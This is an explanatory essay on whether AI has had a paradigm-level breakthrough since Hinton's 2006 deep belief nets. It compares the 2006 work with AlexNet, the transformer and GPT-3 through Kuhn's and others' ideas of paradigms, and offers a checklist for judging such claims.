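# Judging whether AI has had a paradigm-level breakthrough since 2006

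## What was revived in 2006 and what has happened since

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers by adjusting their weights step by step to reduce error. Most systems now called artificial intelligence depend on it, including image recognisers and the language models behind chatbots. Through the 1990s and early 2000s, many researchers doubted that networks with many densely connected layers could be trained. That doubt began to lift around the time Hinton, Osindero and Teh trained such a network one layer at a time in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006). People still disagree about whether anything since then was a breakthrough of the same order or only an improvement on that work, and the answer depends a good deal on what one thinks happened in 2006.

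### Networks, training and tests

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends on an output that depends on the sum. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and the output layer gives the answer, such as which digit the picture shows. Any layers in between are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is deep. The weights start out more or less arbitrary, and a training procedure changes them until the outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody has to write rules for telling a 4 from a 9.

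Frank Rosenblatt's network of 1957 had adjustable weights only between its last two layers. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 how little such a network can compute: it fails even on "one or the other but not both". A trainable hidden layer removes that limit, but then one needs a rule for changing weights that touch the answer only indirectly. The rule that won is backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated on networks with hidden layers in 1986. (Others had already applied the same scheme to related problems, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024).) Let *D* be the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers. Training repeats one small step for every weight *w*:

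*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*D*/∂*w*

Here η is a small step size, and the derivative ∂*D*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one sweep from the output layer back to the input, using each layer's result to compute the one below.

This work and other ideas of the same decade brought researchers back to a subject that many had given up after 1969 (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024), so the revival of 2006 was the second.

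Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Each example takes a few operations per weight, so the total grows with both the size of the network and the number of examples it processes. A benchmark is a public set of test problems with known answers, used to compare methods. The important benchmark for 2006 is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

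### Why depth was a problem

Researchers could already train some networks with many layers in the mid-1990s, when American banks were using convolutional networks to read cheques. Convolutional networks reuse one small set of weights across the whole image, and backpropagation trained them well enough. Dense networks with many layers, in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, were harder to train. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes that training them "seemed out of reach" to many in the field.

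Part of the reason is that the error signal is multiplied by one factor per layer on its way back through the network, and that factor includes the slope of the function that turns a unit's input into its output. The usual function then was the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so after ten layers the slopes alone have multiplied the signal by at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about one millionth. Large weights can offset this, but they can also make the signal grow out of control. Ordinarily, the layers nearest the input hardly learn anything, which researchers call the vanishing gradient problem.

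Labelled examples were also scarce, and computers were slow. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026), a study of machine-learning careers, mainstream researchers thought deep networks were impractical to compute and lacked theoretical elegance.

### The method of 2006

Hinton, Osindero and Teh took a different approach to deep networks. Their network, a deep belief net, was a generative model. It learned to produce images of digits together with their labels, rather than only sort images into classes. The difficulty with such a model is working out which hidden causes lie behind a given image. They illustrate this with a house that suddenly jumps, which could be due to an earthquake or a truck hitting the house. The two events are independent, but once the house has jumped, learning that there was an earthquake makes the truck unlikely. Hidden units become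 dependent on each other in the same way once the image is known, and with hundreds of units per layer, working out the causes exactly is infeasible.

The workaround was to train the network one layer at a time, treating each layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine. This is a network with one visible and one hidden layer and no connections within either, so the hidden units are independent of one another once the visible units are fixed.

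1. Start with the 784 pixels of an image and a layer of 500 hidden units, and use no labels. The hidden units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the image. From their states the network reconstructs the image, and the hidden units respond again, this time to the reconstruction. Each weight changes in proportion to ⟨*vh*⟩ for the data minus ⟨*vh*⟩ for the reconstruction, where ⟨*vh*⟩ measures how strongly pixel *v* and hidden unit *h* are active together. The exact rule would require running this back and forth until it settled. Stopping early is a shortcut that Hinton had named contrastive divergence.
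2. Freeze those weights, pass all the training images through them, and treat the resulting activity of the hidden units as the data for the next machine, with another 500 units.
3. Put a layer of 2,000 units on top and train it on the second layer's activity together with ten units that stand for the ten digits. The labels enter only here.
4. Fine-tune the whole stack. An upward pass from an image adjusts the weights that generate images, and a downward pass from the top adjusts the weights that recognise them.

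Training each layer took a few hours on an ordinary processor, and the test error after this layer-by-layer stage was 2.49%. Fine-tuning halved the error, and the whole training took about a week. Hinton and colleagues also proved that, with exact learning and layers of equal size, adding a layer never lowers a certain bound on the probability the model assigns to the data. Their program used contrastive divergence, which they acknowledge voids this guarantee, so the proof was more a reason for confidence than a description of what the program did.

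This paper did not use backpropagation for fine-tuning, though popular accounts often confuse the two methods. Closely related work combined stacked Boltzmann machines with backpropagation, and that combination became the standard form of the method over the next few years.

The paper sets its result beside the best published figures on the same digits:

| Method | Knowledge of image layout, or extra data | Test error |
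|---|---|---|
| Deep belief net, three hidden layers | None | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | None | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, two hidden layers | None | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer | None | 1.53% |
| Nearest neighbour (copy the label of the most similar image) | None | 2.8% |
| Convolutional network, backpropagation | Layout | 0.95% |
| Support vector machine | Layout, shifted copies of images | 0.56% |
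| Convolutional network, backpropagation | Layout, distorted copies of images | 0.4% |

The new network made 125 mistakes on 10,000 test images, compared with 140 for its closest rival, the support vector machine, a method that looks for the widest gap between classes. When the team left the network running for another six weeks, its count varied between 112 and 131, a range wider than the difference between the two methods. The network also led only on the version of the task that hides which pixels are next to each other. Three years earlier, a convolutional network trained with ordinary backpropagation on distorted copies of the digits had made 40 mistakes.

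The comparison also does not include a dense network with three hidden layers trained directly by backpropagation, since its dense backpropagation networks have only one or two. It therefore shows that the new method worked, but not that the old one would have failed. Someone who judged breakthroughs by benchmark scores would have had little reason to notice this one in 2006.

### A technique or a conviction

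The layer-by-layer method was used heavily, but only for a few years. Between 2006 and 2011 the groups of Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun used it to give deep networks a good starting point before training them with backpropagation. In 2009 two of Hinton's students used it to narrowly beat the best existing system on a standard speech test, which brought several leading speech groups back to neural networks. By 2012 Google was using a version for voice search on Android phones.

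By then researchers had found they could skip the first stage. The main discovery was the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input on unchanged. Its slope is 1 for positive input, so the factor of at most 1/4 per layer disappears. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2018 Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call it "an unexpected and pleasant surprise" that these units made deep networks easy to train by backpropagation alone. Residual connections, which let signals skip layers, later made training even easier.

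In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) called his stacked machines "historical enzymes" because they took researchers from believing that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, and were not needed after that. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that pretraining mattered historically because it helped overcome the accepted wisdom that deep nets were hard to train. On this account, 2006 revived the belief that deep networks could work, but the main technique used afterwards was the backpropagation of 1986.

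Peter Ludlow is harsher. In *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…*, published in 3:16 AM, he says Boltzmann machines have "not much" to do with AI as we know it today.

Both judgements seem right about Boltzmann machines but a little too hasty about the technique as a whole. In 2006, learning without labels set the weights at values from which fine-tuning worked well. It also let the network learn from unlabelled data, which are far more plentiful than labelled data. Rectified units have made the first use largely unnecessary, but the second has become more important. Bengio and colleagues credit it with making very large language models possible, since these learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text before anyone adapts them to a task. Those models train all their layers together and contain no Boltzmann machines, so only the general principle of learning structure before using labels has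 survived, not the paper's procedure.

The claim that 2006 changed minds comes mostly from the people who were trying to change them. The speech groups are better evidence because they had working systems of their own to give up, but they changed their minds because of a 2009 result.

This makes 2006 a difficult standard for judging later breakthroughs. If it counts as a breakthrough because it changed what researchers thought possible, a later event can match it without leaving a lasting method. If a breakthrough must leave a method that the field keeps using, the 2006 paper itself may not qualify.

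### Starting the clock in 2012

Quite a few analysts avoid the problem by starting six years later, with AlexNet. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered this deep convolutional network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into a thousand classes. Bao and colleagues call AlexNet the widely acknowledged starting point and count 2013 as the first year of the paradigm shift. VentureBeat also dated the deep-learning "revolution" from AlexNet when it interviewed Hinton, LeCun and others for the tenth anniversary. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s and recounts their return without mentioning the 2006 paper.

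The evidence for a breakthrough in 2012 is easy for outsiders to see, and nothing in the record for 2006 resembles it. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) notes that nobody submitted a deep-learning model to ImageNet in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet, the only one in 2012, had an error of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up. The paper also cites an older OpenAI estimate that training compute doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

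AlexNet learned from more than a million labelled images, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as basically a convolutional network of the kind LeCun had been building for years, with rectified units and a few other novelties. It was not simply the 2006 method applied to a bigger problem. It is connected to the 2006 work more by Hinton's group and its persistence than by the algorithm.

But 2012 also has a weakness as a birth date, because deep networks were already beating their rivals before that year's ImageNet contest. Dotan and Milli note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won four computer-vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, and the speech results were older still. Those wins lacked ImageNet's audience and perhaps its scale. The 2010 ImageNet contest used about 1.46 million images, while the better-established contest that hosted it used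 fewer than 20,000.

A small circle of researchers found reasons to believe in deep networks around 2006, and everyone else did in 2012. Neither date is wrong as a starting point, but the choice affects the rest of the argument. Someone who starts in 2006 has to consider AlexNet as a candidate for the next breakthrough, while starting in 2012 makes AlexNet the baseline, so any successor has to match a much more visible event.

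The later milestones that enter the argument, up to October 2026, are these:

- 2012: AlexNet
- 2017: the transformer, a network architecture
- 2020: GPT-3, a language model
- 2022: ChatGPT, a chatbot
- 2024: o1, a reasoning model

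## Deciding what counts as a paradigm-level breakthrough

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google China, said in 2018 that AI had had only one breakthrough. Jack Morris, a machine-learning researcher, counts four. Part of the gap is due to timing, since Lee spoke two years before GPT-3 appeared. But he also didn't count the transformer, which was already a year old. The two mean different things by "breakthrough", so they could agree on every date and test score and still reach different totals. The definition therefore has to come before the evidence, and most of the definitions that scholars have applied to AI borrow from a book about the history of physics and chemistry.

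### Kuhn's scientific revolutions

Kuhn (1962) made "paradigm" a common word in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, where he used it in two senses. In the broad sense, it covers everything a research community shares, including its theories, instruments and values. In the narrow sense, it means an exemplar, a solved problem so impressive that others copy it, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists draw on an exemplar for new puzzles, ways to approach them and a standard for judging the answers. Here, "paradigm" means the methods, exemplars and standards of success that a research community shares and works within.

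Most of the time scientists do what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles that their exemplars give them good reason to think they can solve. When results don't fit, scientists usually ignore these anomalies or explain them away. Kuhn thought this stubbornness was useful, since a field that dropped its theories at the first bad result would never get far with any of them. But if the worst anomalies pile up until scientists lose confidence in their basic tools, the field is in crisis, and a rival paradigm can win support. Kuhn called it a revolution when an incompatible new paradigm replaces all or part of the old one.

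The new paradigm also brings new standards, which makes it hard to say by what measure it won. In the seventeenth century, physicists expected to explain motion by particles pushing on one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space with no mechanism, so by the standards of the day it seemed to bring back the "occult qualities" that physics had just got rid of. Many physicists tried and failed to supply a mechanism, and by the middle of the eighteenth century nearly all physicists had stopped asking for one.

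Kuhn called such paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure, but in a postscript he says that an uncommitted observer could still usually tell a later theory from an earlier one by its accuracy and the number of problems it solves. Scientists can also lose explanations when they change paradigms. Before Lavoisier, chemists could explain why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contained phlogiston, a supposed substance of fire. Lavoisier's chemistry couldn't explain the resemblance, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists didn't hold that against a theory.

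Kuhn also thought a revolution could be very small. The discovery of X-rays was a revolution for physicists who worked with cathode ray tubes, but astronomers could treat it as one more fact. So whether something counts as a revolution depends on the group of researchers in question.

### How well this fits an engineering field

The idea of an exemplar applies easily to machine learning. Dotan and Milli say researchers commit themselves to a "model-type", such as neural networks, support vector machines or decision trees, much as Kuhn's scientists commit themselves to a paradigm. A famous success inspires the commitment, which then shapes what people work on. For instance, deep learning did relatively badly at causal and logical reasoning, where other model-types were often better. Researchers who believed in deep learning worked on improving neural networks at these tasks instead of switching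 to another model-type.

Kuhn's idea of crisis fits much worse. He held that a sense of malfunction has to come before a revolution, but Bao and colleagues say that mainstream machine-learning researchers largely failed to anticipate the shift to deep learning, which suggests they had not lost confidence in their existing methods. Engineers can abandon a method that works as well as it ever did because another works better. If a prior crisis were required, deep learning itself would probably not qualify, so crisis seems a poor test for any successor.

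The incompatibility criterion also needs changing, because Kuhn's argument for it is about theories. If a new theory accounts for an anomaly that the old one couldn't, the two must predict different things somewhere, so they can't both be right. But model-types are not theories, as Dotan and Milli point out. Support vector machines and neural networks are not claims about the world, so they can't contradict each other, and a company can use both. A new method can still displace effort on an old one, when people stop improving the old method and building tools for it.

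Kuhn is most useful for thinking about the standards by which methods are judged. Deep learning usually needs large datasets and plenty of computing power, and other methods often beat it on small datasets, so which method wins can depend on how much data the test provides. When the ImageNet database came out in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object before they could recognise one kind well. After the 2012 ImageNet contest, many researchers took the value of huge datasets for granted. Dotan and Milli conclude that ImageNet cannot straightforwardly show deep learning to be better, because the contest presupposes plenty of data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best.

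They add that these standards are partly political. Expensive processors favour rich companies, mass data collection threatens privacy, and ranking methods by accuracy treats explanation as less important. They also cite an estimate that training one especially large model emitted more than three times as much carbon as an average car does in its lifetime. Someone who gives these concerns a lot of weight could accept every score deep learning has achieved and still deny that the field has progressed as much as the scores suggest.

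The argument goes a bit too far as an account of 2012, though. The rival teams in the ImageNet contest had accepted its error rate as the score, and AlexNet beat them on it, although they could still dispute how much the contest mattered. The worry is more serious for later candidates, because people already committed to deep learning have often designed the tests.

### Technological paradigms and disruptive products

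The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's idea to engineering in 1982. He defined a technological paradigm as a shared pattern for solving a chosen set of technical problems, using particular scientific principles and materials. Engineers who work within it follow a trajectory, improving the trade-offs that the paradigm defines as important. For deep learning, one could say the problem is to lower a measured error, the principle is to adjust weights step by step, and the materials are large datasets and chips that do many multiplications at once. The trajectory is towards bigger networks and more data.

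This suits AI better than Kuhn's original, since a new technology can take over without the old one being false or in crisis. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how finely one describes the principle. The transformer continues the same trajectory if the principle is "adjust the weights of a layered network", but starts a new one if the principle is "process a sentence one word after another", as many language networks did before 2017.

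People often confuse both ideas with disruptive innovation, a theory about markets that Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School set out in *The Innovator's Dilemma* in 1997. In Christensen's theory, a disruptive product starts out worse by the measure that most customers use. His best-known example is the disk drive. New, smaller drives held less data than established customers wanted, so the leading manufacturers had little reason to pursue them. Makers of desktop computers bought them anyway because they cared more about size. The small drives then improved until they were good enough for the established customers too, and many of the old leaders lost their business.

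AlexNet won from the start on the measure that vision researchers already used, which puts it closer to what Christensen called a sustaining innovation than a disruptive one, however radical its method was. ChatGPT, by contrast, brought language models to a mass public in 2022, but it used a kind of network that researchers already knew well. Sales and user numbers can show that something important happened, but they are weak evidence that researchers have changed how they build learning systems.

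### Where scholars have drawn the lines in AI

The computer scientist Nello Cristianini places the major shift in AI before deep learning's revival. Cristianini (2014) applied Kuhn's concepts to the contents of AI's longest-running conference series. He looked for a change in the success stories the field celebrates, since these teach newcomers what kinds of question and answer are appropriate. He returned to the subject in *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (Cristianini, 2019). He says early researchers wanted to discover the principles behind language or vision and then build machines from them, much as space engineers work from the laws of physics. Starting in the late 1990s, more and more researchers settled for machines that produced the right behaviour by exploiting statistical patterns in data.

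He describes three shortcuts that made this cheap:

- Researchers stopped asking for explanations and accepted correlations. Translation programs, for example, swapped elaborate rules of grammar for huge tables that matched phrases in one language with phrases in another.
- They used data "from the wild", meaning text, images and records that already existed because people had made them for other purposes.
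- They replaced direct feedback with proxies. A search engine could count a click as a sign that a result was relevant, without asking the user.

Cristianini calls changing what counts as success "the very essence of a paradigm shift". By that standard, the shift was well under way before 2006. The deep belief net and the support vector machine it narrowly beat on handwritten digits belong to the same paradigm, since both learned from examples and neither had to explain what makes a digit a 4. GPT-3 arguably belongs to it too, because it used the first two shortcuts on a much larger scale, learning statistical patterns from text that people had written for other reasons.

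Vasant Dhar, who studies data science and business, starts from the same philosopher's ideas but finds more revolutions. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) divides the history of AI since the 1960s into four paradigms and attributes each shift to a bottleneck that the previous paradigm could not overcome.

| Dhar's paradigm | Exemplar | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
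| Expert systems | Rules that human experts supply | Extracting knowledge from experts was slow, and large rule sets became brittle |
| Machine learning | Rules or networks learned from data | People had to turn raw data into suitable features by hand |
| Deep learning | Deep neural networks | Developers tuned each application to one task |
| General intelligence | Pretrained deep neural networks | Nobody can be sure when to trust the output |

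He calls the paradigm of large pretrained models "general intelligence", a name that doesn't imply they match people at everything. His example is a model that predicts pneumonia. Under the earlier paradigms, developers trained it on one hospital's cases, and it might do badly at another hospital nearby. A pretrained model draws on knowledge about other diseases and places, and people can use it for tasks that nobody trained it to do.

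Dhar's last step, to a fourth paradigm, is the most disputable and the one that matters for the period since 2006. In the version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* that appeared in Communications of the ACM, he acknowledges that the exemplar of the fourth paradigm is still the deep neural network. If a paradigm is an exemplar, then the fourth is just a pretrained version of the third. He also says there that an old paradigm may coexist with its successor, so he doesn't require the new one to replace it. Part of his case is that AI has gone from being an application to being a general-purpose technology, like electricity. This is an economic claim about how AI is used, so it has the same limits as evidence from markets.

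His case looks better by Cristianini's standard. Researchers used to count a system as a success if it did one thing well, but with pretrained models they began to expect it to do many things it had not been specifically trained to do. This changed what counts as success, even though the way of adjusting weights stayed the same. The two men therefore disagree less than it seems. Their disagreement is about whether a change of goals is enough for a paradigm shift when the learning principle has not changed.

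Other writers apply an even lower standard. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, credits prompt-based learning with bringing paradigm shifts to AI and to the study of language. Prompting means steering a pretrained model by writing it instructions. It changed how people use these models, but one can prompt a model without changing how it learned, so a sceptic could accept every fact in the claim and still see no new way of building learning systems.

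### Kai-Fu Lee's single breakthrough

Quartz reported that Lee called the programs making headlines for diagnosing cancer or beating people at Go and chess "mere applications that were run on top of the one breakthrough", which was deep learning. He told his audience not to expect an age of many discoveries. Quartz dated the breakthrough to 2012 and described it as a merger of the neural networks of Hinton's group in Toronto with Fei-Fei Li's belief that showing algorithms more data mattered more than perfecting them, which had led her to build ImageNet.

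Lee usefully distinguishes a method from what people achieve with it. A program that beats a Go champion has not necessarily changed how anyone builds learning systems. But not all of Lee's examples used deep learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves.

His definition treats anything that uses deep learning as an application of it. This rules out the transformer and would rule out every later language model, whatever it could do. Only a method that didn't use deep learning could count as a second breakthrough. The definition is also a problem for the one breakthrough he accepts. If anything built on an earlier discovery is just an application of it, then AlexNet, which learned by backpropagation, was an application of work from 1986.

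In *On Model-Based vs Model-Blind Approaches to Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a talk, Darwiche (2017) comes close to accepting that consequence. He grants that AI applications had become impressive but says they rested on technology more than fifty years old, and that what universities taught about AI had hardly changed. His position is consistent, but it makes the standard almost impossible to meet. Nearly every invention builds on earlier technology, and a test that rules out everything that does so can't separate a large change from a small one.

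### Three levels of change

With a single threshold, people have to argue about what a word means. Using three levels makes it easier to see where they disagree. The levels rank a change by how much of the method it alters, regardless of its consequences.

A refinement is a better component inside an unchanged method. For example, researchers adopted the rectified linear unit by swapping one activation function for another and leaving the rest of the network alone. Dotan and Milli note that people often consider this change essential to the revival of deep learning, so a refinement can matter enormously. Residual connections are a borderline case. They are probably refinements, because a convolutional network with residual connections is still a convolutional network. However, they alter the architecture and a large part of the field adopted them, which could place them one level up.

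A new standard recipe is a new architecture, training signal or data source that most of the field adopts while still using deep learning. Pretraining is the clear example. Researchers first train a model on a large body of general data, usually to predict the next piece of text, and then adapt it to particular tasks. This changed the source of the data and the order of the work. Dhar's fourth paradigm also fits this category, which leaves open whether to call it a revolution.

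AlexNet is harder to place. It was basically an old kind of network, so one could describe it as a few refinements plus faster chips and a bigger dataset. To specialists in hand-designed image features, though, it looked like the end of their way of working. The middle level seems about right, because labelled photographs on that scale were a new data source for deep learning and the combination became standard in computer vision.

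The highest level is a new learning principle, a way of building learning systems that replaces deep learning. Any clear example predates deep learning, and the best is the shift Cristianini describes from writing rules to learning from data. A modern equivalent would lead the main laboratories to stop training many-layered networks.

The borderline case at this level is a new training rule that replaces backpropagation but keeps the layers. Hinton's 2006 procedure was something like this, since it trained a deep network without backpropagation. The definition of deep learning used here doesn't specify how to calculate changes to the weights, so a new rule would reach only the middle level. Someone who thinks backpropagation is the essence of deep learning would put such a rule at the top level, and should say so in advance.

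On this scale, the layer-by-layer method of 2006 was at most a new standard recipe. Deep learning as a whole was a much bigger change once it had replaced hand-designed features. A later development could therefore easily match the 2006 method and still fall well short of deep learning.

### A checklist to complete before looking at the evidence

Kuhn observed that in a dispute between paradigms, each side uses its own paradigm to defend it. Writing down the standards for a breakthrough before seeing the results doesn't remove that circularity, but it makes the standards harder to adjust afterward. The claim that pretrained language models were a breakthrough can serve as an example.

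1. **Level claimed.** Choose one of the three. Here it would be a new standard recipe. Without a stated level, a defender can announce a new principle and fall back on a refinement when challenged.
2. **Comparison date.** Say what the candidate has to improve on, and for whom. Here it could be language research at the end of 2012, so that pretrained models get no credit for AlexNet.
3. **Novelty.** Name the part that is new and its closest ancestor. For pretraining, one ancestor is the unlabelled first stage of the 2006 method. Old ingredients needn't sink a claim at the middle level, provided that the combination is new and someone can say what it added.
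4. **Performance.** Pick a test that supporters of the older methods would accept, and decide how far above the earlier trend the result has to be. A gain worth several years of ordinary progress means more than a new record, since steady progress also produces records. Note what the new method does worse, too. Dhar says that deep learning is far superior to earlier paradigms at perception but poorer at explanation.
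5. **Efficiency.** Ask how much training compute the old method would need to match the new one. If nobody has checked, a larger budget may be passing for a better idea.
6. **Displacement of old methods.** Decide what researchers would have to stop doing, how many of them, and by when. At the middle level, most language researchers would have to stop training a separate network from scratch for every task. At the highest level they would have to give up deep learning. Some survival of the old methods is compatible with either.
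7. **What would count against the claim.** Name a result that would make a supporter withdraw it, with a date. The claim about pretraining would fail if, say, five years after GPT-3, networks built for a single task still did better on most language problems at equal cost. The deadline matters because supporters of a model-type can always blame a failure on too little data or computing power. Dotan and Milli compare this to the way physicists protect Newton's laws from an awkward measurement by blaming the instruments.

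## Listing the candidates and finding what was new in each

Morris's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI*, which Freethink reprinted, lists four candidates: AlexNet, the transformer and the language models that followed it, training on human feedback, and reasoning training. The list is convenient for testing novelty because it covers most of what people nominate. Morris argues that all four were old ideas applied to new data. Judging that claim requires knowing how each one works and which parts someone had already built.

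### AlexNet

AlexNet takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a probability for each of a thousand classes. It has eight layers of weights, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, arranged like this:

1. The first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of 11 by 11 weights per colour. The network slides every filter across the picture, four pixels at a time, and computes a weighted sum at each stop. The result is a map of where one simple pattern, such as an edge or a blob of colour, occurs.
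2. Rectified linear units turn negative sums into zero. Pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood.
3. Four more convolutional layers apply filters to the maps from the layer below, so they can respond to combinations of patterns.
4. Three dense layers combine all of this, and the last one gives the thousand probabilities.

Backpropagation adjusted all 60 million weights, using 128 photographs at a time. Training went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times and took five or six days.

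The design was old. Kunihiko Fukushima proposed a similar hierarchy of feature detectors in 1980, and by 1990 LeCun's group had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Krizhevsky and colleagues left out the first stage of the 2006 method, which trained on unlabelled data, although they expected it would have helped.

The data and the chips were much newer. Until shortly before, labelled image collections had held tens of thousands of pictures. A network with 60 million weights can more or less memorise a collection that small and then fail on new pictures, a problem called overfitting. ImageNet had over 15 million pictures, labelled by people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The team trained the network on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many multiplications at once. They wrote a fast program for convolutions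 and split the network across two GPUs because one had too little memory. Schmidhuber's group had already trained convolutional networks on GPUs, though not on this dataset.

The team also reported how much several of its training tricks contributed. The points in this table measure the share of photographs for which the network's first guess was wrong.

| Trick | Precedent | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
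| Rectified linear units | Hinton's group, 2010 | A small test network learned six times faster |
| Wider network on two GPUs | Similar layout by Schmidhuber's group | 1.7 points fewer errors |
| Damping a unit when its neighbours are active | A related scheme from 2009 | 1.4 points fewer |
| Pooling over overlapping neighbourhoods | Ordinary pooling | 0.4 points fewer |
| Random changes of colour | Altering images was common | Over 1 point fewer |
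| Random crops and mirror images | Common | No figure, but heavy overfitting without them |
| Dropout (switching off half the units at random) | Hinton's group, 2012 | No figure, but heavy overfitting without it |

On the 2010 contest's test images, AlexNet's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best published rival, a gap of 8.2 points. The four tricks whose gains were reported in percentage points account for about 4.5 points when added together. Their combined effect could differ from that sum, but it suggests that a plainer convolutional network would still have won if the team could keep it from overfitting.

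Before AlexNet, no convolutional network of its size had trained on as many varied photographs and beaten features that experts had designed. In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". The photographs can't be the whole explanation, because researchers had been competing on them since 2010, and the runner-up in 2012 had them too but used hand-designed features and lost by about ten percentage points. AlexNet's error, the share of photographs for which all five of its guesses were wrong, was 16.4% when it averaged five networks trained on the contest's photographs alone. The winning entry reached 15.3% by adding two networks that had first trained on the whole of ImageNet, which was already a kind of pretraining, though with labels.

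### The transformer and large-scale pretraining

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. They processed a sentence one word at a time, updating a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarised the words so far. Each state depended on the previous one, so a GPU had to process the words in order even though it could have worked on all of them at once. Information from the first word also had to survive 49 updates to reach the fiftieth.

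Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced this with attention, which lets every position draw directly on the others. Each word enters as a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The network multiplies it by three learned weight matrices to get three new vectors. The key and the query determine how strongly words connect, and the value holds the information that a word passes on. For a whole sentence, with these vectors stacked as the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*, the operation is:

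Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

Here *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose that, for the words "the cat sleeps", each key has four entries and the query for "sleeps" is (2, 0, 1, 1). These numbers are made up, but a real model gets them from training.

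| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| sleeps | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The new vector for "sleeps" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 0.91). Two thirds of the weight went to "cat", so the verb's vector now carries information about its subject. Dividing by √*d*ₖ offsets the tendency of dot products to grow with the number of entries in the vectors. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one word, and the softmax is so flat there that hardly any error signal would pass back through it.

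Each layer of the full network runs eight attention operations in parallel, followed by a small dense network of rectified units. The network also adds a code for each word's position, since attention alone ignores word order. *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that residual connections replace the gates that recurrent networks used to counter vanishing gradients.

Most of the transformer's design had precedents too. Bernhard (2023), in *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention*, traces attention to Bahdanau and colleagues, whose work Luong and colleagues developed further. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary dot-product attention is identical to theirs apart from the division by √*d*ₖ, and that earlier systems let the words of one sentence attend to each other. Nearly all of those systems also used a recurrent network, while some others used convolutions to process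 words in parallel. Much of the novelty in the 2017 paper was in removing both recurrence and convolution. The team makes only a narrow claim to be first, that to their knowledge no earlier model had relied on attention alone to turn one sequence into another.

That transformer learned to translate, which requires matched sentences in two languages, but pretraining requires only unlabeled text. At every position in a passage, the model gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. If "sleeps" follows "the cat" and the model gave it a probability of 20%, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Raising the probability to 50% reduces the error to about 0.7. The network sets the attention scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so it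 can train on every position in the passage at once without seeing the answers.

Morris traces this way of measuring error to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists closer precedents. Researchers first pretrained vectors for single words and fed them to a separate network for each task. Later they pretrained recurrent networks, and by 2018 they were pretraining whole transformers and then fine-tuning them, which means training the same network further on labelled examples of one task. This removed the need for a separate architecture per task, but each task still required thousands of examples or more.

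GPT-3, the subject of Brown and colleagues' paper, used almost the same architecture as OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), only the attention patterns differed. But GPT-3 had 175 billion weights instead of 1.5 billion, and it trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues tested whether a model of that size could pick up a task from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A user might write "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, milk:" and leave the model to continue. The weights stay fixed, so anything the model gets from the examples lasts only while they are in the prompt.

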